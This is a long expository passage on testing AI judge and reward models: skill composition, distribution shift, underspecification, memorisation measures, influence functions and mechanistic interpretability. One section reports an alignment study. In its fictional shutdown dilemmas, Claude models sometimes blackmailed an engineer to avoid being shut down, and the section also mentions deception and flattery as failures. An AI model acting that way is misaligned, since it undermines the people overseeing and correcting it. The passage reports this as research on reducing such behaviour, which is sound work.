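Other experiments also suggest that a model needs practice at combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on two mathematical skills at a time, each practised separately. The models often solved more than 69 per cent of single-skill problems but mostly failed when a problem needed both skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two-part problems, and its accuracy on three-part problems rose from 40 to 69 per cent.

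Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that RL on problems with three to five linked parts helped only if the model had first imitated some two-part solutions. Otherwise the model didn't improve at all, even though it could do the individual parts. They say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A likely explanation is that RL can only reinforce successes that sometimes happen. Yuan's model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, whereas a model that starts on three-part problems may almost never earn a reward. However, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that after RL, a model could find solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts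 before training.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports the most useful of these results for anyone with a small label budget. Its models wrote programs that transform coloured grids, and a problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts worked. Training on 250 suitable examples of two-step programs raised success on new ones from 0 to 33.6 per cent. An example was suitable only if no single operation could do the same job. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally would not qualify, because rotating it by half a turn gives the same result. In one comparison, training on examples that really needed two steps gave a success rate of 18.3 per cent, while training on examples that a single operation could replace gave 0.6 per cent.

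The library ratings have the same weakness, because all three fit both multiplying the two scores and taking the lower one. The two rules give different ratings for the estate agent's lone objection, so labelling an objection like that is probably more useful than labelling another complete refutation.

### Solving problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have stored the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so solving an open problem is strong evidence of synthesis, provided the problem really was open. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), the keeper of the list soon pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print.

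In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was general-purpose and not trained specially for mathematics. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that a proof checker verified every step of all ten.

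Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems the model had failed to solve, so the ten results don't show how often it succeeds.

The training data may well have included the techniques in these proofs, but that doesn't weaken the evidence, because synthesis means combining known methods in a new way. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. The results don't show that a model will combine what it knows whenever a task requires it.

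Mathematics also has an advantage over philosophy and much of medicine, because a program can check a formal proof. Suppose a model finds a correct argument once in 100 independent attempts. With an automatic checker, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that 500 attempts include a correct argument, and nobody has to read the failures. Without one, an expert has to read 100 arguments on average to find a correct one, which would cost $3,300 to $10,000 at the earlier rates. The checker can also supply rewards for RL, so mathematical models can practise combining what they have learned far more than a few hundred expert ratings would allow. Informal proofs still need specialists to check them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that its attempts were hard to verify without expert review.

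The mathematical results make it plausible that a language model can produce a new philosophical argument, but they are little evidence of whether a judge model combines standards as its experts would. A project could test that directly by keeping every critique with middling centrality and middling strength in the argument dataset out of training, then comparing the judge's ratings of those critiques with the experts'. Thirty expert ratings would cost about $1,000 to $3,000. If individual ratings scatter by about 0.2 around the rule, their average is accurate to about 0.04, which is easily enough to distinguish a judge that multiplies the two scores from one that takes the lower score.

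## Does a good score carry over to different kinds of case?

Held-out critiques may combine centrality and strength in new ways, but they come from the same kinds of text as the training data, and the same experts rated them. Cases in real use often differ from the training data in more ways. Researchers call cases in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one.

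### What can change

The source *D* determines how often each case *x* comes up and how likely each label *y* is for that case:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

A distribution shift is a change in either part. For example, a hospital might train a model on its own scans and then lend it to other hospitals.

- **Different inputs.** Another hospital's scanner produces sharper images. The scans look different, but the correct diagnosis for each patient is the same.
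- **A different mix of subgroups.** The model gets 95 per cent of scans right for a common variety of the disease and 60 per cent for a rare one. If the rare variety makes up a tenth of cases, overall accuracy is 91.5 per cent. At a specialist clinic where it makes up half, accuracy is 77.5 per cent, although the model does no worse on either variety.
- **A different labelling standard.** Experts elsewhere count borderline growths as malignant, whereas the first hospital's experts called them benign. The same scan now has a different correct label.

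The hospital can calculate the clinic's figure from scores it already has if each variety looks the same in both places. To find out how well the model works on scans from the new scanner, the hospital needs labels for some of those scans. A change of standard is harder to deal with, because a model that learned the old standard perfectly will get every borderline growth wrong, and no test that uses the old labels can reveal this.

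### Leaving out a whole source

The basic test for a shift is to train a model on some sources and test it on one left out of training. With several sources, each can be left out in turn. Suppose four hospitals supply 100 labelled scans each. The developer trains a model on hospitals A, B and C and tests it on D, then trains another on A, B and D and tests it on C, and so on.

| Test | Accuracy |
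|---|---|
| Random split of all 400 scans | 88% |
| Hospital A left out | 85% |
| Hospital B left out | 84% |
| Hospital C left out | 86% |
| Hospital D left out | 61% |

These invented figures show why the developer should report each hospital's score separately. The average over the four hospitals is 79 per cent, which isn't representative of any of them. The random split hides the problem with D because it puts some of D's scans in the training set. Testing on a left-out hospital needs no extra labels, but the developer must not use that hospital to choose settings. The results are also weak evidence about a fifth hospital, which could turn out like A or like D, and more scans from the same four hospitals wouldn't change that.

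The argument dataset allows a similar test. A developer could train on everything except the 168 positions that come from books, then test on those. The developer could also train on Emery Cooper's 946 ratings and test on the 512 from the other raters, which would show whether a judge had learned one person's standard. The second test would be mild, since all the raters used the same rubric.

### Reward models and other people's preferences

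In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models in roughly this way, except that they trained on one source and tested on the others. In their six datasets, each prompt has two responses and a label showing which is better. Three datasets are about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three are about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

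The experiment imitates a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model, the weak teacher, trains on half of the training data using the dataset's own labels. It then labels the other half, and a larger model, the strong student, learns from those labels. One version uses a Llama model with 1 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 8 billion as the student, and another uses Qwen models of similar sizes.

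Success means that the student beats its teacher. If both learned from source *S*, and *A* is their accuracy on a test from *T*, the gain is

$$\text{gain}(S,T)=A_{\text{student}}(S,T)-A_{\text{teacher}}(S,T)$$

This is the in-distribution gain when *T* is the same as *S*, and the out-of-distribution gain otherwise. The table gives some results, in percentage points, for students that simply learned from the teacher's labels.

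| Student | Trained on | Tested on | In-distribution gain | Out-of-distribution gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama | Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A variant that encouraged confident predictions did worse in one case. A Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gained 1.2 points on that dataset but lost 0.4 on Anthropic Harmless.

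The paper's title makes the results sound worse than they are. With the simple method, the student beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 pairs of different datasets. Many of the smallest gains and losses could be due to chance, since repeated runs typically varied by 0.2 to 0.8 points. The in-distribution gain was also a poor guide to the out-of-distribution gain, with a correlation of only about 0.28 across the 24 pairs.

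The raw accuracies are more worrying. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 got 75.7 per cent of comparisons right on that dataset but only 54.4 per cent on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would give 50. A student trained on Anthropic Helpful got 72.6 per cent of that dataset's comparisons right, so the low score is not simply because they are too hard.

On a new dataset, students trained with the simple method scored 6.4 points lower on average than a strong model trained on that dataset's own labels. Le and colleagues calculated that 5.2 of those points would remain even if the student had learned from the source's original labels instead of the teacher's. So a project that pays for more accurate labels from the same source may still have most of this gap.

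The study can't show which kind of shift was responsible, because the datasets differ in several ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People chose the better response in Anthropic Helpful, whereas UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings. If the same pair of responses would get different labels in two datasets, no model can match both labels unless its input specifies which standard to apply.

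### Staying close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on one dataset damages general knowledge the student had from pretraining. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model. While the student learns, ANCHOR compares its internal representations with those of the copy. These are the numbers that a model computes for each token on the way to its answer. The training then minimises

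$$\text{preference loss}+\lambda\times\text{average squared difference between the representations}$$

λ determines how strongly the student must resemble the copy. The smallest value tried, 0.0001, worked best. Larger values kept the student too close to the copy to learn the task.

For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 points to 8.2. Stopping the training earlier also helped, but less, with a gain of 3.8 points. ANCHOR was the best method, or tied for best, in 41 of 60 comparisons.

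ANCHOR didn't help everywhere. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 gained 0.3 points in-distribution but scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Changing λ or anchoring different layers of the model didn't fix this. The teacher's mistakes weren't the main cause, because a large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also did worse than the small teacher on Anthropic Helpful. The two datasets may just reflect different preferences.

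### When the prompt states the standard

Two users of the same system can also want different things. A lawyer may want a brief legal definition of armed robbery, while someone running a safety workshop for teenagers may want a long, casual explanation. A reward model that has learned only one general standard for a good answer will misjudge what one of them needs.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 1,097 items. Each item has four responses to the same basic request, written in different styles, and four prompts, each making a different response the most suitable. For each prompt, the reward model has to give the most suitable response the highest score. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which test whether the model still prefers the same response when the wording changes.

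The best of 24 reward models chose the right response 49.27 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. When models only had to choose between two responses, the top score was 69.97 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and the team inspected only a fifth of the items by hand, so some of the intended answers may be debatable. Even so, the scores suggest that reward models often fail to follow a standard stated in the prompt.

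### Why a held-out test can't always choose between models

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a model can learn the wrong standard without anyone noticing. Someone is training a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. From these comparisons, a reward model could learn to prefer either large boxes or red boxes.

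| Model's rule | Held-out test from the same source | Small red box against large blue box |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the large box | 100% | 100% |
| Prefer the red box | 100% | 0% |

A larger held-out test from the same source wouldn't help, since it would contain only more large red boxes and small blue ones. This problem is called underspecification, which means that several models can fit both the training data and the test but behave differently on other kinds of case.

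D'Amour and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. The models had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test, but differed much more on stress tests, such as classifying pixelated photographs or eye scans from an unfamiliar type of camera. Researchers could not tell from the ordinary test results which model to use.

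Scarce expert feedback makes underspecification more likely, because a few hundred labels rule out fewer models than a large dataset would. Pretraining can then determine which rule the model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of principles for an AI's behaviour, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values.

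Adding a small red box beside a large blue one would separate the two rules, but someone first has to suspect that the model is using colour. Another remedy is to ask people for their reasons. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models to base each preference on the feature mentioned in the person's stated reason, such as the size of the box. In simulated robot tasks, this gave up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods on cases that differed from the training data. Written reasons cost more than labels, but they can rule out shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

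### Accuracy on the line

Held-out tests often predict performance on other kinds of case quite well, despite underspecification. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies lay close to a line for a wide range of models and distribution shifts, so models that did better on one test generally did better on the other. The new ImageNet test sets described earlier are an example of this pattern.

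*Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes how to use such a line. A tester measures both accuracies for several models, fits a line, and reads off the expected out-of-distribution accuracy of another model from its in-distribution accuracy. Suppose the line is

$$\text{out-of-distribution accuracy}=0.8\times\text{in-distribution accuracy}-5$$

and models typically fall within 3 points of it. Models that score 60 and 90 in-distribution should score about 43 and 67 out-of-distribution, so the held-out test has chosen the better one. Two models that both score 80 should each score about 59, but one might actually get 56 and the other 62. The line and underspecification are therefore compatible. The held-out test can identify models that are much better, but it can't choose between models that do equally well on it.

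For some shifts, the relationship is weak or absent. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the relationship was sometimes reversed. The table shows the accuracy of four Llama students trained on HelpSteer3. In SEAM, the pretrained strong model writes reasons to help the weak teacher choose its labels.

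| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Confidence-based | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

SEAM was by far the worst method on HelpSteer3 and the best on Anthropic Helpful. Among the first three methods, the one that scored best on HelpSteer3 was the worst on both other datasets. With ANCHOR included, the best scorer on HelpSteer3 also did well on them. Four methods are too few to establish a trend, but they show how unreliable the line can be when the models differ in how they were trained.

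A line that fits well can also mislead. *Data Curation Matters* links such misleading predictions to model collapse, where a model gives the same answer to everything. Suppose half of the models have collapsed and score 50 per cent on both tests, while the rest score around 80 and 70. A line through the two groups will fit well, but it can't be used to predict which of the working models will cope best with the shift. The tester should remove collapsed models before fitting the line.

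Two out-of-distribution tests will seem to agree if models with higher in-distribution accuracy do better on both, which makes it harder to tell whether one test can stand in for the other. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore subtracts the part of each out-of-distribution score that in-distribution accuracy predicts, then measures the correlation between the remainders. It applies this method to language models fine-tuned on as few as 128 examples, which is close to the size of many sets of expert feedback.

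### Training on the test's own kind of case

When a model fails a test, training it on similar cases will probably raise its score. But the test is then in-distribution, so the score is weaker evidence of how the model will do on other kinds of case. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at Anthropic.

Earlier tests put language models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of such cases. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, had Claude respond to them, and trained the model on responses that avoided the wrong action. They also tried training on responses in which Claude explained its ethical reasoning. In a separate dataset, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem,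 and Claude gave advice based on its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
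| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The models trained on the two datasets in the last rows did about equally well on the test, but they differed in an automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues used to look for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice did better than the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas before releasing it, shows the same pattern. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

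There is good evidence that the reasoning affected the test score. Misbehaviour fell from 15 to about 3 per cent when the researchers improved only the responses and kept the dilemmas similar. It rose from about 1 to 19 per cent when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution. It is less clear why training on the advice gave better results in the audit, because the advice differed from the other training data in its situations as well as its reasoning. The audit also covers a limited set of failures, so a good result there doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

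Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But fixes for specific failures can work more widely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten specific failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The search scored each method on several benchmarks at once, which probably ruled out many fixes that worked on only one.

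## Can an answer be traced to training examples or read from the model's insides?

The tests so far use only a model's answers. When a judge model rates a critique correctly, a developer may also want to know which training examples the rating depended on. The most direct way is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the rating changes.

### Removing examples from a small expert set

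A team with a few hundred expert ratings can run this experiment because it only has to repeat the fine-tuning. Leaving out one critique at a time would take 10,290 runs for the 343 critiques in the judge experiment described earlier, at 30 runs per critique. The team can instead fine-tune on random subsets, as Feldman and Zhang did.

The team fine-tunes 100 copies of the pretrained model, each on a random 70 per cent of the critiques, so about 70 copies train on any given critique and about 30 do not. The team then compares how often each group gives that critique the expert's rating. The experiment needs no new labels, and if one run takes ten minutes, all 100 take about 17 hours.

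The difference between the two groups estimates the memorisation score, but the two accuracies are worth reading separately, as these invented figures show.

| Correct when trained on it | Correct when not | Score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.05 | The judge can get the rating from other critiques or from pretraining |
| 90% | 30% | 0.60 | The judge needs this example to get its rating right |
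| 25% | 20% | 0.05 | The judge never learned the rating, even with the example |

Unusual but valid examples also score high, so a high score doesn't mean that the rating is wrong or that the team should delete it. Memorisation is still possible when the score is low, because all 100 copies had the same pretraining, and a verdict they recall from it will look just like one they work out.

With only 100 copies, the scores are also noisy, with a standard error of at most about 0.11. Even if the judge had memorised nothing, around eight of the 343 critiques could score above 0.22 by chance.

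The same runs also show whether training on one critique helps with another, but this comparison is noisier. With 100 held-out critiques there are 34,300 pairs, and nearly 800 of them could exceed 0.22 by luck. The team should therefore trust only very large effects, say above 0.45, and check those pairs for near copies.

Feldman and Zhang also tried training a network once on all the images and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 memorised images in CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. It found far fewer because the rest of the network had already learned from the images that were supposed to be left out. A team testing a judge should likewise start each copy from the original pretrained model, not from a judge that has already been trained on all the ratings.

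### Counterfactual memorisation in text

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 small language models on each of three text collections, which would be infeasible with present-day models. They gave each model a random quarter of about two million documents. A document's score was the share of its tokens that models trained on it predicted correctly, minus the share that the other models predicted correctly.

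Tables, text in capital letters and documents in several languages scored highest, followed by news reports of particular events. Templated notices about stock options scored only about 0.04, because models could learn the template from the other notices. The hardest documents also scored low, because models couldn't learn them even when trained on them.

The method's main weakness is that it takes too much computation to use on the models people actually use. The models in the study also went through their training data 60 times, far more often than most language models do in pretraining.

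### Comparing a continuation with its usual probability

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining altogether. They split a training text into a beginning *p* and an ending *s*, and compare the probability of the ending after its true beginning with its average probability after unrelated ones:

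$$\text{ratio}=\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}\qquad\qquad P(s)\approx\frac{1}{5000}\sum_{i=1}^{5000}P(s\mid q_i)$$

Here each *q* is a beginning drawn at random from the training data. Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.06 after "The murder was committed by" and an average of 0.02 after random beginnings. The ratio is only 3, so the name is probably common. An obscure name with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.00002 has a ratio of 3,000. A text counts as memorised if both the ratio and the probability after the true beginning are high enough.

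In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55 and 90 per cent of the texts that counted as memorised under earlier measures failed this test. The team also retrained models for 50 texts, and on these the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation.

The measure is a poor fit for a judge, however, because an ending can be rare in general and still follow from its beginning, like the next numbers in a long count. A good judge gives a rating of 0.25 a high probability after a critique that deserves it and a low one after most others, even if the critique was not in its training data. The ratio would then be high without any memorisation, because the rating follows from the critique. Tiwari and colleagues also warn that their random beginnings may be unsuitable for models trained further after pretraining, which include any fine-tuned judge.

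### Matched texts that the model never saw

A better comparison uses texts that the model cannot have memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open language model, with 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its training ended. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it exactly reproduced the tokens that followed.

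| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced | Rate for unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For short endings, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was no more than the model achieved on text it had never seen, but for long endings hardly any was. The 0.04 per cent came from a single supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

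To decide about one text, the team compares its score with those of *N* unseen texts, called controls:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

A small value means that few unseen texts do as well. With 99 controls the smallest possible value is 0.01, so limiting false alarms to 1 per cent requires at least 99. Expert cases held out at random make excellent controls. But a rating is even shorter than ten tokens, and a good judge will also give the right rating to many controls. Experts' written comments suit this test better, because a judge is unlikely to reproduce 50 tokens of a comment it wasn't trained on.

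The test depends on a good match between the two groups, and a text that fails it may still be in the model's memory. A second experiment compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. The model gave passages covering 68.5 per cent of the older book a higher probability than anything in the newer book's own prose. Yet the passages it was likely to produce within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3 per cent of the older book. So a judge that never reproduces an expert's comment may still have stored it.

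### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without training again. The formula uses the gradient of the model's error, which lists how fast the error changes as each parameter changes. For a training example *z* and a question *z′*, the estimated influence is

$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The two gradients show whether the same parameter changes would help with both cases. *H* is the curvature of the error, or how quickly the gradient changes. Where the curvature is high, removing one example moves the parameters less, so the formula gives a smaller effect.

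For example, a model might have two parameters, with gradients of (2, 1) for the training example and (3, −1) for the question, and curvature of 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The influence is 2 × 3/4 + 1 × (−1)/1 = 0.5, so the example helped. Without the correction for curvature, the figure would be 5.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, but developers usually stop earlier. Large models also have too many parameters to compute *H* exactly, so researchers approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the resulting estimates still find the right examples. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For the questions that only the model trained on those sentences got right, they counted how many of the removed sentences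 were among the ten training sentences with the highest estimated influence.

For one grammatical pattern, as in "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences were the right kind. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent on one corpus and 26 per cent on Wikipedia. Many of the rest were still relevant in some way. For a question about the capital of France, they might include sentences that mentioned Paris but not France.

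Influence functions have also had discouraging results for fine-tuning. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that they performed poorly in most of the settings it tested, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which their estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting examples. A project with a few hundred ratings has little reason to rely on these estimates, because its dataset is small enough to retrain the model and measure those effects directly.

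### Facts and reasoning draw on different data

Influence functions are more useful for questions about pretraining, where retraining isn't an option. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions each. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers.

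| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Answers to the mathematical questions seemed to draw on documents that showed a method. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or a program for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. For factual questions, each answer mostly had its own set of influential documents.

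The team found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in part of the collection, but outside the top 500, so the answers weren't simply missing from the documents. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, and rare documents outside it might matter more. Sindlinger and colleagues' results also suggest that the rankings miss much of the relevant material. That is reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it doesn't easily explain such a large difference between the two kinds of question.

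Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Generalization V.s. Memorization*. They searched the pretraining corpus for pairs of related phrases, one from a task's input and one from its output, and measured how closely the models' output probabilities followed how often each pair occurred together. This relationship was strongest for factual questions, the only tasks where it grew stronger in larger models. In translation and reasoning tasks, larger models produced more novel output.

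A correlation with frequency is weak evidence of memorisation by itself, because common phrases may also be easier to predict by general rules, and counting phrases misses paraphrases. But two very different methods agree, which makes the distinction between facts and reasoning more believable. Neither study tested judgements about arguments, so neither shows whether a judge recalls published verdicts or applies a general method.

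### A network whose algorithm researchers could read

Researchers can also look for the method inside the model. The best-known success is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which examines a small transformer trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112. The count restarts from 0 when it reaches 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

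The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other 70 per cent, as a lookup table would. After much more training, it got those right too. This is grokking, the delayed generalisation mentioned earlier, and the network's weights showed what it had learned.

The method works like a clock. On an ordinary clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines them using a standard identity:

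$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *w* sets how far around the circle each step goes. The network scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals 1 only when *c* is correct. On one circle, a wrong answer beside the correct one can score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several circles with different step sizes, on which different wrong answers score close to 1.

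The weights also showed that the network had built most of a general rule while it was still failing the held-out test. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the general method while still relying on the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only when training removed the memorised solution, which used larger weights that the training penalised.

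More training may not fix a judge with poor test results. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model reached about 98 per cent accuracy on familiar sums but stayed at 0 per cent on a held-out combination, however long it trained. Fine-tuning on expert ratings resembles the grokking experiments in one way, since the model trains on a small set many times. In pretraining, a language model trains on most texts only about once, so *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) had to adapt the definition of grokking.

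Reading weights is also harder when nobody knows which method to look for. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses a better mathematical description to show that networks trained on multiplication around a loop had learned a tidy method that turns multiplication into addition. Earlier researchers had used the wrong description and thought the networks had learned something much messier than the clock. There is no comparable mathematics of good arguments, so failing to find a rule in a judge's weights would be very weak evidence that it had only memorised.

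### Separating memorised content by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate some memorised content without knowing the model's method. They used curvature, which also appears in influence functions and measures how sharply the error rises when the weights change in a particular direction.

A single memorised example usually has high curvature, because a small change in the wrong direction destroys the memory. But each memorised example depends on a different direction. If 1,000 examples each have a curvature of 100 in a direction of their own and 2 in a direction they all share, the average curvature is 0.1 in each individual direction and 2 in the shared one. Directions with low average curvature are therefore more likely to hold memorised content.

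The team split some of a language model's weights into components, ordered them by average curvature and deleted those with the lowest. Before the edit, the 7-billion-parameter model recited 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards it recited 3.4 per cent. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
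| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

This fits the finding that facts and reasoning draw on training data differently. An experiment with images is even clearer, because the team had planted the memorised content by giving 10 per cent of the training images random labels. Before the edit, the network reproduced 81.6 per cent of these labels. Afterwards it reproduced 3.5 per cent, and it gave the true label for 66.5 per cent of the mislabelled images. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

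The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. On one problem the edited model set out the right steps, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised such sums, or precise calculation may depend on narrow mechanisms that few other tasks use. Low curvature therefore shows that a component is specialised, but not necessarily that it holds memorised material. Curvature also works better for groups of examples than for single ones. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that curvature could be used to detect when an image generator started memorising, but not to tell how often it copied a particular image.

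A team could try the same edit on a fine-tuned judge and measure how its accuracy changes on training critiques and on held-out ones. If accuracy fell only on the training critiques, the deleted components probably held memorised ratings. If it fell equally on both, the judge probably used those components to assess critiques in general.

### Memorisers that seem to learn rules first

If a model learns what a group of cases has in common before it learns the details of each case, this may look like evidence that it forms general rules. Jian and Manning (2026) made this argument about GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model began to distinguish verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", from verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk", about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish verbs within each group. A simple program that counted which words followed each verb made these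 distinctions in the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 had a bias towards abstraction that the counting program lacked.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that this doesn't follow. They simulated learners that only memorise. Each learner keeps a separate record for every verb, has no representation of groups and carries nothing over from one verb to another. In one of them, the estimated probability that a word follows a verb is

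$$\hat P=\frac{\text{count}+k}{n+kV}$$

Here *n* is the number of words the learner has seen after that verb, *V* is the size of the vocabulary (1,000 words), and *k* determines how cautious the learner is. After one observation, a learner with *k* = 0.01 gives the observed word a probability of about 9 per cent. A learner with *k* = 1 gives it only 0.2 per cent, barely more than the 0.1 per cent for every other word. Changing *k* alone was enough to reverse the order of learning:

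| *k* | Groups first | Individual verbs first | Tie or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |

A second memoriser, which moved smoothly towards the correct probabilities without random variation, seemed to learn groups first in 85 per cent of runs.

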